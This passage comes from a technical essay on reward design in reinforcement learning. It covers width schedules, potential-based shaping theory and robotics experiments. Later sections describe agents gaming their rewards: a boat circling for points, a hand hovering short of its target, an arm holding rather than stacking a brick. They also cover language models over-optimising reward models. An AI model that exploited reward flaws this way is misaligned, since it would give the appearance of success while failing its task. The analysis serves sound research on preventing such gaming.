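| Baseline, then more baseline | 0.541 ± 0.112 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.502 ± 0.423 |

These are again averages of five runs. Controllers trained on the narrow reward from the start typically failed to bring the second X-point into place. When the point was in the wrong position, they received a low score and very little indication of how to raise it. The smooth minimum that combined the scores made this worse, because when the X-point score was very low, progress on the other scores barely raised the total reward. The wide intervals show that some runs went much better than others, so the narrow peak made success less likely but still possible.

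Training with the wide reward first and then switching to the narrow one reduced the X-point error by 57%. In the control (fourth row of the table), more training with the wide reward reduced the error only to 0.541 cm, so most of the improvement came from the narrow reward. The shape and current errors were slightly higher than in the control, but the differences were not statistically significant.

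The switch to the narrow reward came when the agent could learn from it. An X-point error of 0.669 cm scores 0.63 on that reward, which is well up the side of the peak.

The experiments do not show whether one abrupt switch works better than gradual narrowing, because the gradual schedule was used only in the easy task and the switch only in the hard one, the snowflake. A schedule is meant to help an agent find the peak, and in the easy task the agent was already there. Gradual narrowing therefore had little to offer in that test, and it might have done better on the snowflake.

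### Letting the error set the width

A schedule driven by a clock narrows the peak whether or not the agent has improved. Xie, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KungfuBot*, tied the width to the agent's own error instead. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate kung fu, dancing and other fast motions, with a separate policy for each motion. Most of the tracking terms have the form

exp(−x/σ)

where x is usually a mean squared error, so the corresponding distance is √σ. Training keeps a running average of the error, x̂, and applies this rule at every step:

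σ ← min(σ, x̂)

The width starts large. It shrinks when the robot's average error falls below it, and it never grows again.

In one example, a punch from a low stance, σ for the head and hands fell from 0.000994 after 5,000 training steps to 0.000556 after 10,000, 0.000370 after 50,000 and 0.000318 after 150,000. If the positions are in metres, these values correspond to distances of about 3.2, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.8 cm. Most of the narrowing happened early, and it slowed by itself as easy improvements became rarer.

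Xie and colleagues justify the rule with a bilevel problem, which is one optimisation inside another. The inner one finds the errors that give the highest total reward for a given σ, and the outer one picks the σ that makes those errors smallest. Their solution is to set σ equal to the average error. But the derivation treats everything else affecting the return as a linear function of the errors. The curve exp(−x/σ) bends upwards everywhere, and adding a straight line doesn't change that, so the point where the total slope is zero gives the lowest total reward, not the highest.

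Setting the width σ to the current error x has a simpler justification, the same one as for the bell curve. The slope at x, (1/σ) · exp(−x/σ), is largest when σ = x, so this choice keeps the reward as sensitive as possible to the next improvement.

Narrowing the peak in step with the error also keeps the size of the reward steady. An error equal to σ earns exp(−1), or about 0.37, whether the error is 3 cm or 3 mm. The critic therefore has less to relearn as the peak narrows than it would if σ shrank on a fixed schedule. However, the average reward no longer shows progress, so the engineer has to log the errors instead.

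This may partly explain why a moving width worked here and not in the tokamak. The learning algorithms also differed. Xie and colleagues used PPO, which learns from fresh attempts and then discards them, so the critic is never trained on rewards from a much wider peak. Nobody has isolated either factor, and the tasks differ in most other ways.

In a comparison with four fixed settings, ranging from coarse to fine, the adaptive width came close to the best result on every motion, while each fixed setting did well on some motions and worse on others. This is good evidence that the rule reduces the need for tuning, but weaker evidence that narrowing the width during training helps, because no single fixed setting gave every motion the width that suited it. A policy trained from the start with the final width the rule reached for its motion might have done equally well.

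The complete system also tracked motions much more accurately than two earlier systems with fixed widths. On easy motions, for example, its average position error was 53 mm, against 234 mm for the better of the two. But the systems differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the width.

Since σ can never grow, a brief period of unusually low error could leave the peak permanently too narrow. Averaging the error over time reduces that risk but does not remove it.

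### Precision only where the task needs it

A robot that kneels to pick up a ring needs to position its hand accurately when it grasps the ring, but not on the way down. In *HuMI*, Nai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the width of the peak depend on the hand's target speed. They too used a Unitree G1, and wanted it to follow human demonstrations more closely than existing controllers, whose errors were often 4 to 6 cm.

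The bell curve for the hand's position has a width of 1 cm when the reference motion moves the hand at 5 cm/s or less, and 10 cm at 10 cm/s or more. Between those speeds, the width changes linearly. A 3 cm position error gives a reward of 0.91 during a fast movement and 0.0001 during a slow one. The width for the hand's orientation varies in the same way, from 5° to 20°. The robot receives these hand rewards only while the reference motion moves its base at less than 2 cm/s.

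Unlike a schedule, this rule does not change during training. The width depends on the reference motion, which the critic can observe, so a given situation always has the same reward.

Nai and colleagues also used a schedule. The hand terms have a weight of zero until training step 10,000, and the robot learns only to move its whole body roughly correctly. Between steps 10,000 and 15,000, the weight rises to 0.5 and the smallest position width shrinks from 10 cm to 1 cm. A whole-body term with a width of 30 cm remains throughout, so the robot still gets guidance when it is too far off for the narrow term to help.

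With the adaptive design, the robot squatted and picked up a bottle in 17 of 20 trials. It succeeded in 5 of 10 with a fixed design that used the tightest widths and the full weight from the beginning, regardless of speed. When it failed, it typically fell over in the deep squat or settled into an awkward pose from which it couldn't continue. A plausible explanation is that a large reward for hand accuracy trains the robot to reach accurately at the expense of its balance.

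With so few trials, a gap this large would come up by chance about 8% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The comparison also removed the speed rule, the limit on base speed and the schedule together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Changing the weight instead of the width

A designer can also leave the smooth term's shape alone and reduce its weight. If the reward is

sharp term + w · smooth term

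then lowering w towards zero leaves only the sharp term at the end. This removes whatever bias the smooth term introduced, such as the robot hand's tendency to stop short to save motor effort. Narrowing the peak keeps some guidance near the goal, whereas fading it out leaves the agent with hits and misses. Neither method rescues an agent that the smooth term has already led into a dead end. The hand pressed against the screen would stay there with w = 0, since none of its attempts reach the target.

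The designer still has to decide how fast to lower w. *Learning to utilize shaping rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) avoids that decision by learning the weight during training. This is another bilevel problem, in which the inner optimisation trains the policy on the weighted sum and the outer one adjusts the weight to raise the task reward alone. The method can only work if the task reward varies, because an agent that never succeeds gets the same task reward under every weight.

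Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, adjust the balance by comparing two policies. They call the designer's extra terms the heuristic reward. Let J be a policy's return from the task reward and H its return from the heuristic reward. Their method, HEPO (heuristic-enhanced policy optimization), trains one policy π_H on the heuristic reward alone and another policy π to

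maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

So π may use the heuristic terms as long as it does the actual task at least as well as a policy that cares about nothing else. To enforce this, the algorithm gives the task reward a variable weight and maximises

(1 + α) · J(π) + H(π)

If π does worse at the task than π_H, α goes up and the task reward counts for more; if it does better, α goes down, though never below zero. With α = 3, the task reward counts four times as much as with α = 0. Each policy collects half of the attempts and both learn from all of them, so the method needs no more simulation than ordinary PPO.

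The constraint has no effect if the heuristic terms are so poor that π_H never succeeds. J(π_H) is then zero, so any policy satisfies the constraint. As a result, α does not rise, and the method reduces to a plain sum of the two rewards.

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five runs each, using the carefully engineered heuristic rewards that came with the benchmarks. Training on the task reward alone generally did worst. A fixed sum of the two rewards did slightly worse than the heuristic reward alone, possibly because the right weight differs from task to task. HEPO did best, with a 62% chance of beating the heuristic reward alone, a modest but statistically significant advantage.

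They also tried HuRL, a 2021 method that changes the weight of the heuristic term during training. It outperformed training on the task reward alone, but not training on the heuristic reward alone. However, the task reward is sharp in only some of these tasks. In the manipulation tasks it is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, but in the locomotion tasks it measures distance or speed.

The difference was larger when the heuristics were poor. Twelve graduate students with varying experience wrote reward functions for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. Half of them developed their rewards using HEPO and half using PPO, so that the results would not favour either method. Lee and colleagues then trained policies on all twelve rewards. On a scale where 1 is the result of PPO with the benchmark's own expert reward, the averages of the middle half of the runs were:

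| Method | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the heuristic reward alone | 0.44 | 0.37–0.52 |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 0.85–1.03 |

HEPO was significantly better than PPO on nine of the twelve rewards. Some of the students' rewards had badly chosen weights, and two had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

HuRL's score of zero shows that reweighting a smooth term over time can fail completely, but this is one method on one task. HEPO's success suggests that the weight should respond to how well the agent is doing at the task. Replacing π_H, the policy HEPO compares against, with one trained only on the task reward lowered performance notably, because such policies are often so bad that beating them proves little. HEPO isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy, and it trains two policies at once, which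 takes a lot of compute for large language models.

### When the smooth term is gone

If an engineer removes the smooth term partway through training, the effect should depend on how often the agent succeeds by then. If the robot hand still lands 10 cm from the target on average, with action noise of 1 cm, it practically never hits and learning stops. If it lands 2 cm away on average, about 16% of attempts hit, so about 94% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both hits and misses, and the hand could keep learning from the sharp term alone. The sharp term would also preserve the hand's accuracy, since every miss loses reward.

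The policy is more likely to lose habits that don't affect the sharp term. Suppose the smooth term had also taught the hand to move gently. Once the smooth term is removed, a small remaining incentive, such as discounting that favours faster hits, could gradually make the hand rougher without lowering its success rate. Even a small incentive can push a robot far, as when Bora's humanoid twisted its waist to the limit because no term in the reward opposed it.

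The experiments above provide little evidence on this question. None of them removed a smooth term after it had served its purpose and then tracked how the policy changed. The second phase of the snowflake training comes fairly close, since the plasma kept its general shape while the controller learned more precise X-points. But the reward still included terms for the shape and the current, so the controller was still rewarded for maintaining them. An engineer who fades out a smooth term can check for such changes by logging the term's value after its weight reaches zero.

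## When a smooth term leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

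The smooth term can stay in place throughout training without changing which policy is best if the agent loses exactly as much reward for moving away as it gains for moving closer. A smaller reward would not have stopped the agent from circling, because even a small net gain per lap adds up over many laps. Fading the reward out during training might have stopped it, but the agent would also have lost its guidance.

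### What a lap earns

In Klassen's example, the bicycle occupies one of four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions gives a reward of -1, entering the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. A designer who wants the bicycle to find the goal sooner adds a reward of 3 for every move to the right.

With this bonus, riding straight from the first position to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But moving right and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that shuttles back and forth for long enough can earn more than any agent that finishes.

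Now give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and pay the agent the change in potential on each move:

| Move | Task reward alone | With a bonus for moving right | With potential differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position right | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One position left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Right and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

The potential differences add 3 on the way out and subtract 3 on the way back, so shaping adds no net reward over the lap, and the agent still receives the original penalty for two moves. Shaping also adds no net reward over any longer loop, because the agent finishes at the potential it started from.

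### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, extended this idea to tasks with discounting. Let Φ(s) be the potential, which can be any function that gives each state a number. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

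To see why, add up the shaping rewards over an episode, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything cancels except the two ends, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Here T is the number of steps. The agent does not choose its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if the episode goes on forever, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal. The proof does not depend on how well the potential is chosen, so even random numbers would leave the best policy unchanged.

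Suppose the robot hand's potential is the smooth term, which is about 0.9 at 10 cm from the target. With γ = 0.99, a hand that stays there receives 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step, for a discounted total of −0.9 over an endless episode. If the designer instead added the smooth term directly to the reward, the same hand would receive 0.9 per step, or 90 in total, far more than a single success bonus of 1.

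Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that any other form of shaping can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. Suppose a shaping term gives more reward for one route between two states than for another, and no potential can account for the difference. Someone could then construct a task in which the original reward slightly favours the other route and the shaping reverses the choice.

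In a particular task, though, many other rewards leave the best policy unchanged. For example, a bonus too small to close the gap between the best policy and the next best cannot change which policy is best, whatever its form. The chapter *Reward Shaping* calls the result a partial converse because it also assumes something about the transitions between states. The chapter traces the invariance result back to Porteus in 1975. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

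### Why the potential must end at zero

Most episodes do end, and then γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. Suppose a screen stands 10 cm in front of the target and touching it ends the episode. The hand can hit the screen after 10 steps, or go round it and reach the target after 100 steps for a reward of 1. It starts 50 cm away, where the potential is 0.062. The returns are:

| Outcome | No shaping | Potential kept at the end | Potential set to zero at the end |
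|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the screen after 10 steps | 0 | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Reaches the target after 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

If the final state keeps its potential, crashing into the screen becomes the better policy. Setting the potential of every final state to zero restores the original ranking of the policies, because the last step then removes all the potential the hand has built up. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) applies the same rule to episodes that a time limit cuts off. A non-zero final potential also preserves the ranking if every episode ends in the same state and either all episodes are equally long or γ is 1, because it then adds the same amount to every episode's return.

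Under this rule, the last step can earn very little. A hand that moves onto the target from 2 cm away receives a success bonus of 1 and loses a potential of 0.996, so it gains only 0.004, because it has already received most of the bonus on the way there. If the designer multiplied the potential by 5, the net reward for the last step would be almost −4. Reaching the target would still be the best policy, but an agent whose value estimates all start at zero would at first treat the last step as a mistake. Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend keeping the potential below the goal reward when the estimates start at zero.

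The rule also removes a source of guidance, because two failed attempts that end 45 cm and 55 cm from the target now have the same total, −0.062. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) raises this objection and leaves the final potentials in place, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

Potential-based shaping does not help an algorithm that compares only the returns of whole episodes. In group-relative training, every attempt in a group starts from the same state, so the shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each undiscounted return, and this term cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean return. Shaping can help only if the algorithm judges individual steps using value estimates that are still wrong.

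### A different starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains the benefit. The proof concerns Q-learning, whose value estimates are called Q-values. After each action, the algorithm moves that action's Q-value part of the way towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value for the next state.

Compare two learners that move the robot hand from 50 cm to 10 cm in one step and receive no task reward. One starts with all Q-values at zero and receives potential-based shaping. Its estimate is off by

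(0.99 × 0.895 − 0.062) + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 0.824

The other receives no shaping, but its Q-values start at the potential of each state. Its estimate is off by

0 + 0.99 × 0.895 − 0.062 = 0.824

The two learners therefore make the same correction. Wiewiora shows by induction that this remains true for any sequence of experiences. The second learner's estimates are always higher by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The usual ways of choosing an action depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so the two learners also behave identically.

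Potential-based shaping thus works like a starting guess that experience gradually corrects. It can guide exploration before the agent finds the goal, but it can't fix a wrong sharp term. If the sharp term rewards touching an object when the designer wanted the hand to grasp it, touching remains the best policy whatever potential is used.

A poor guess can also slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when Q-values start below their optimal values, the number of steps needed to first reach the goal may be exponential in the size of the problem. When they start too high and the environment is deterministic, the number is only polynomial, because the agent lowers its estimates for the actions it tries and switches to ones it has not tried.

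The ideal potential equals the optimal value function. Every optimal action then earns a total of zero, and every other action earns less. Ng and colleagues approximated this potential in a grid where a move went in a random direction one time in five. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the wasted moves. In another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag.

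Even with a perfect potential, how quickly an agent learns depends on its initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the optimal value function as its potential in a 25 by 25 grid. With Q-values starting at 0, it learned quickly. With Q-values starting at 1 or −1, it did not converge within 100,000 steps. At 1, trying any action lowers its estimate, so the agent has to try them all. At −1, trying even a poor action raises its estimate, so the agent may keep repeating it.

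Murphy restricts the equivalence to the tabular case, where the algorithm stores a separate number for each state. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict. A neural network changes its estimates for many states at once, so there is no exact counterpart to setting each one separately. With a neural network, shaping is often the more practical way to supply the guess.

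### Adding a constant to the potential

With discounting, adding the same constant c to every potential changes each step's reward by γc − c, even though the differences between potentials stay the same. At γ = 0.99, subtracting 100 from every potential adds 1 to the reward at every step.

Müller and Kudenko use this to compensate for a mismatch between the rewards and the starting estimates. To shift each reward by b, they add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final ones. In Mountain Car, where every step has a reward of −1, a shift of b = 1 cancels this penalty and leaves only the shaping reward on ordinary steps. The final potential must still be zero, so the last step's reward is about 99. The shift therefore replaces the penalty on each step with one large reward at the end, which discounting makes larger the sooner the agent reaches it.

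They tested this with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and used the car's speed as the potential. Among the shifts they tried, only 0 and 1 reliably produced a policy that solved the task, and a shift of 1 gave the best policies over ten runs.

The one-time reward at the end of an episode can also mislead a learner. In Cart Pole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Shifts of zero or less helped, but with positive shifts the agent hardly learned to balance the pole, probably because each fall then brought a large reward. In a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, the correct shift helped the agent learn very quickly in some runs. In others, the agent got stuck returning to a square where it had once received the one-time reward because the time limit ended the episode.

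Discounting has another side effect, which is that small progress can earn a negative reward. For a positive potential, the shaping reward is negative whenever the potential rises by less than

(1 − γ)/γ · Φ(s)

At 10 cm from the target, the robot hand must advance about half a centimetre per step to get a positive shaping reward. Within 3 cm, even a jump straight to the centre of the target gets a negative one. The best policy doesn't change, because staying put gives an even lower reward, but an agent whose estimates start at zero may rate both moving closer and staying put as bad and try something else.

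Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by using 32 to the power of Φ as the potential. With the right constant, the smallest increase in Φ that earns a positive reward is the same everywhere. For γ = 0.99 it is 0.0029, about a third of what the hand needs at 10 cm with the ordinary potential.

### The guarantee on a running robot

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which a neural network trained for a limited time seldom reaches. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the guarantee holds in practice for a simulated humanoid that had to run at a commanded speed. They trained it with PPO on a baseline reward, and then added three smooth terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 60 cm and symmetrical legs. One version added these terms directly, and the other added them as potential differences.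 They ran each version ten times.

The potential form sped up learning only slightly. This is roughly what the theory predicts for PPO, because with an accurate critic, the shaping doesn't change the advantages, and so doesn't change the policy gradient. But the final results had a lower variance between runs (0.95) than those of direct shaping (1.91) or the baseline (2.03).

The potential form's clearest benefit was in tuning. When Jeon and colleagues multiplied the weight of each term by factors from 0.1 to 10, the potential form gave much more consistent results than direct shaping. With direct shaping, large weights made the robot run worse in order to collect the extra reward. The torso term hurt running the most, since a running body leans and sways. Direct shaping also had more influence on the robot's height, which averaged 59.6 cm, almost exactly the height term's target, compared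 with 63.9 cm with the potential form.

Both forms corrected a fault in the baseline policy, under which the robot ran with its legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns. The potential version also earned slightly more baseline reward than the baseline policy. The smooth terms evidently helped training find a better solution to the original task, a benefit not covered by a guarantee about optimal policies. These results come from one simulated robot with three particular terms.

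Jeon and colleagues also broke one of the theorem's conditions. Training was unstable when they discounted the potential, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping reward but kept 0.99 for the return. The effect of this change is easy to calculate:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The term in brackets has the safe form, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The remaining term is direct shaping at 1% of its full weight, so the robot still has a small incentive to stay in states with a high potential. This incentive matters little next to velocity rewards worth up to 15 per step, but it could matter a great deal in a task whose only other reward is a rare success bonus.

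### Potentials that change or depend on the action

Designers increasingly learn the potential instead of writing it by hand. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses a learned measure of progress in robot manipulation, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets potentials from a model that interprets images and keeps improving them during training. The second paper relies on Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 result that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time. The sum still telescopes as long as the agent loses the same value on leaving a state as it gained on arriving. If an update between arrival and departure raises the state's potential from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent loses 0.3 more than it gained.

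Chen, Schomaker and Cruz (2024), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Continuous Robotic Reaching Tasks*, learned a potential while training an arm of a Baxter robot to reach to within 10 cm of a goal. They divided space into 10 cm cells and ranked past episodes by return. A cell's potential is its number of visits in good episodes minus its number in bad ones, divided by its visits in both. A cell with 30 good visits and 10 bad ones gets 0.5. This method needs no expert knowledge, but some episodes must earn higher returns than others. The task reward ensured this because it already penalised the arm less when it was nearer the goal.

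Over 20 runs in simulation, the learned potential gave clearly higher average rewards than the same algorithm without it. (The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁸ exaggerates the certainty. It is far too small for a comparison of 20 runs with 20, and probably treats neighbouring episodes of the same training curves as independent.)

The theorem does not strictly cover this set-up. Chen and colleagues leave γ out of the shaping reward, as Jeon and colleagues did. They also store the shaped rewards in a replay buffer of 10,000 steps. Episodes last at most 100 steps and the potential is updated after each episode, so the critic learns from a full buffer of rewards based on 100 or more different potentials. The experiment is therefore evidence that a learned potential can help, but not that the guarantee holds for it. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*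 (Bahrpeyma, 2026), it is unresolved how the speed at which such a reward adapts relates to the stability of the agent's learning.

A potential may depend on the action as well as the state, which lets a designer recommend particular actions. The agent must then add the potential back when it chooses an action, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains. Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9, and their potentials are 0.3 and 0. Shaping lowers each learned value by its potential, to 0.7 and 0.9, so an agent that chooses the action with the higher learned value chooses the wrong one.

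### Rewarding discovery

Some smooth terms measure what the agent has learned instead of where it is. Intrinsic motivation is the general name for rewards that encourage exploration, such as a bonus for seeing something the agent could not predict. In a well-known failure called the noisy television, an agent with such a reward may stop in front of a screen that changes channels at random, because it can never predict the next picture.

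*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to add exploration bonuses without changing the best policy. The agent receives the bonuses during the episode, then loses their accumulated total, adjusted for discounting, on the last step. In two small grid tasks, this prevented the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training.

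Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that knowledge does not lose its value when an episode ends. Their alternative is a potential that depends on the agent's entire training history and carries over from one episode to the next. (A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, treats everything the agent has observed so far as part of its state.)

Such a potential need not be zero at the end of an episode, so it can temporarily favour a different policy. Lidayan and colleagues proved that this effect disappears over time if the potential has an upper limit and never falls. The total it can still gain shrinks until no policy can earn more than a negligible amount from it.

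In one test, an agent chose among 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers it had tried. Once the agent had tried all 100, the shaping reward was the same whichever lever it pulled, and it settled on the one that gave a reward. When the agent was instead given a bonus for varied behaviour, it kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others.

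Lidayan and colleagues also compared three ways of rewarding displacement from the bottom of the valley in Mountain Car, using PPO and ten runs for each. When they rewarded displacement directly, the car went further uphill early in training but learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the rewards. Using displacement as an ordinary potential neither helped nor harmed learning. They suggest that the car lost its reward each time it rolled back, which it has to do to build up speed. When the potential was the greatest displacement so far, smoothed over training, the car lost no reward by rolling back, and it learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping.

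Müller and Kudenko did get an ordinary potential to work in the same task, but they used speed instead of displacement and DQN instead of PPO. Either difference could explain the better result.

The theorem about potentials that never fall does not specify how long their influence lasts. While the record displacement is still rising, a worse policy can earn more shaped reward than a better one, and an engineer who stops training then may end up with the worse policy.

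## How each kind of term is exploited

A car exploits a smooth term when it stays off the hilltop because arriving would end its displacement rewards. A designer might conclude from cases like this that only smooth terms are prone to exploitation.

The argument for sharp terms has two premises: the check accepts an outcome only if the agent has done the task, and the agent can raise its reward only by producing outcomes that the check accepts. If both are true, more reward always means more success at the task. The second premise holds as long as the agent can't alter the check or its stored result. The first is a factual claim about a particular program, and it fails if the program accepts any outcome in which the agent has not done the task (a false positive).

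Smooth terms reward outcomes short of the goal, so an agent can usually find a way to collect reward from them without reaching it. Whether training comes to favour this behaviour, as the argument against smooth terms claims, depends on how much reward it earns compared with reaching the goal.

### What hovering earns

As in the previous section, a robot hand that stays 10 cm from the target collects about 0.9 per step from the smooth term, for a discounted total of about 90 at γ = 0.99. If touching the target ends the episode and gives a bonus of 10, the hand earns far more by hovering than by touching the target.

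Even with a time limit, the best policy is to hover until the last moment and then touch the target. Touching it now earns 10, but waiting one more step and then touching it is worth 0.9 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.8, and the same comparison applies at every step. In general, waiting is better whenever 0.9 is greater than (1 − γ) times the bonus. At γ = 0.99, the bonus has to exceed 90 to prevent this. At γ = 0.9, hovering is worth at most 9 and the bonus of 10 is enough, so whether a reward function is safe can depend on the discount factor.

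The designer can also let the episode continue after success and give the sharp term on every step inside the target. Staying there then earns about 2 per step, or 200 in total. Alternatively, the designer can subtract 1 from the smooth term, so that hovering loses 0.1 per step and any positive bonus makes finishing better. But a hand that loses reward at every step may do better by crashing to end the episode. The potential-based form from the previous section removes the incentive to hover without creating an incentive to crash, provided that the potential is zero at the end.

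These figures all assume that the hand can touch the target whenever it tries. If a try succeeds with probability p and a failed try ends the episode with nothing, trying is worth p times the bonus. At p = 0.5, the bonus would have to exceed 180 for trying to be worth more than hovering. An agent that still misses often therefore has more reason to hover than a skilled one under the same reward.

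### Bricks and boats

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, met this problem when they trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. An episode lasted 150 steps. At each step, the arm received a reward for the furthest stage it had reached:

| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
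| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

During the design of these rewards, one agent held the brick but did not stack it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Suppose 100 steps remain and the arm earns nothing during the five steps it takes to place the brick. With the weights in the table, holding the brick earns 25 and stacking it earns 95. But if a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to stack earns more on average only if the arm succeeds more than 26% of the time.

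Another agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna first described this reward as depending on the height of the brick's bottom face. She later corrected this in a comment, saying that the agent received a fixed reward once that face was more than 3 cm up. So the agent exploited a threshold term, and flipping the brick was a false positive.

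OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more than human players on average.

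The targets acted as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, as Google DeepMind (2020) describes, but the researchers who trained the boat had not added that reward. They used the game's own score and assumed that it reflected finishing the race. The reward is also not smooth, since the boat either hits a target or misses it.

In these cases, the agents exploited rewards they could collect repeatedly, which gives little support to the idea that they exploit smoothness itself. The boat and the bicycle that rode in circles could keep collecting the same reward without losing it, and the hovering hand and the arm that held its brick did so by staying still. Designers can look for such loopholes by checking for any reward, sharp or smooth, that the agent can collect repeatedly.

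### Over-optimising a reward model

A language model usually receives its reward once per answer, so it can't accumulate reward by staying near a goal without reaching it. But it can still exploit a reward model, which gives a graded score to any text, including text unlike its training data, and will score some of that text far too high.

For example, suppose that answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 5, and that the reward model scores almost all of them perfectly. One answer in 10,000 has a quality of 0 but triggers a flaw and scores 8. Picking the answer with the highest score out of n samples gives:

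| Samples n | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 1.8 |

At first, searching harder finds better answers. Later it mostly finds the flaw in the reward, and quality collapses while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a second reward model in place of the true reward. Over-optimisation also makes it hard to choose which version of the trained model to keep, because the latest version has the best score but perhaps not the best answers, as *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) points out.

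One remedy is to limit how much a very high score can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that has an upper bound, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Let x be the score of the model's answer minus the score of a reference answer from the starting model. Their reward is

1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, is steepest at x = 0, where training begins. Going from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the reward by 0.38, but going from 5 to 10 raises it by only 0.007, so the model gains almost nothing from the extreme scores that flaws tend to produce. Although the robot hand learned badly where its reward curve was flat, the designer wants this curve to be flat at extreme scores because they are untrustworthy.

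Fu and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters using PPO and eight versions of the reward or reward model, as well as the unmodified score. Another language model then compared the answers with those of the starting model. Some of the results, with win rates corrected for length, were:

| Reward | Win rate | Answer length relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 0.1% | 2.2× |
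| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0% | 3.4× |
| Score rescaled between its lowest and highest values so far | 67.0% | 1.3× |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3× |

Training on the unmodified score made the model much worse, with a win rate far below the 50% expected of a model that had learned nothing. Clipping also bounds the reward, but it did no better. This is plausibly because the bound depends on a running average of the scores, so it rises as the model learns to get higher scores.

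The position of the curve mattered too. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid centred on x = 3 instead of 0, which is much closer to a sharp term, and it worked worse. The model improved slowly at first because its answers started on the flat part of the curve, and it later hacked the reward.

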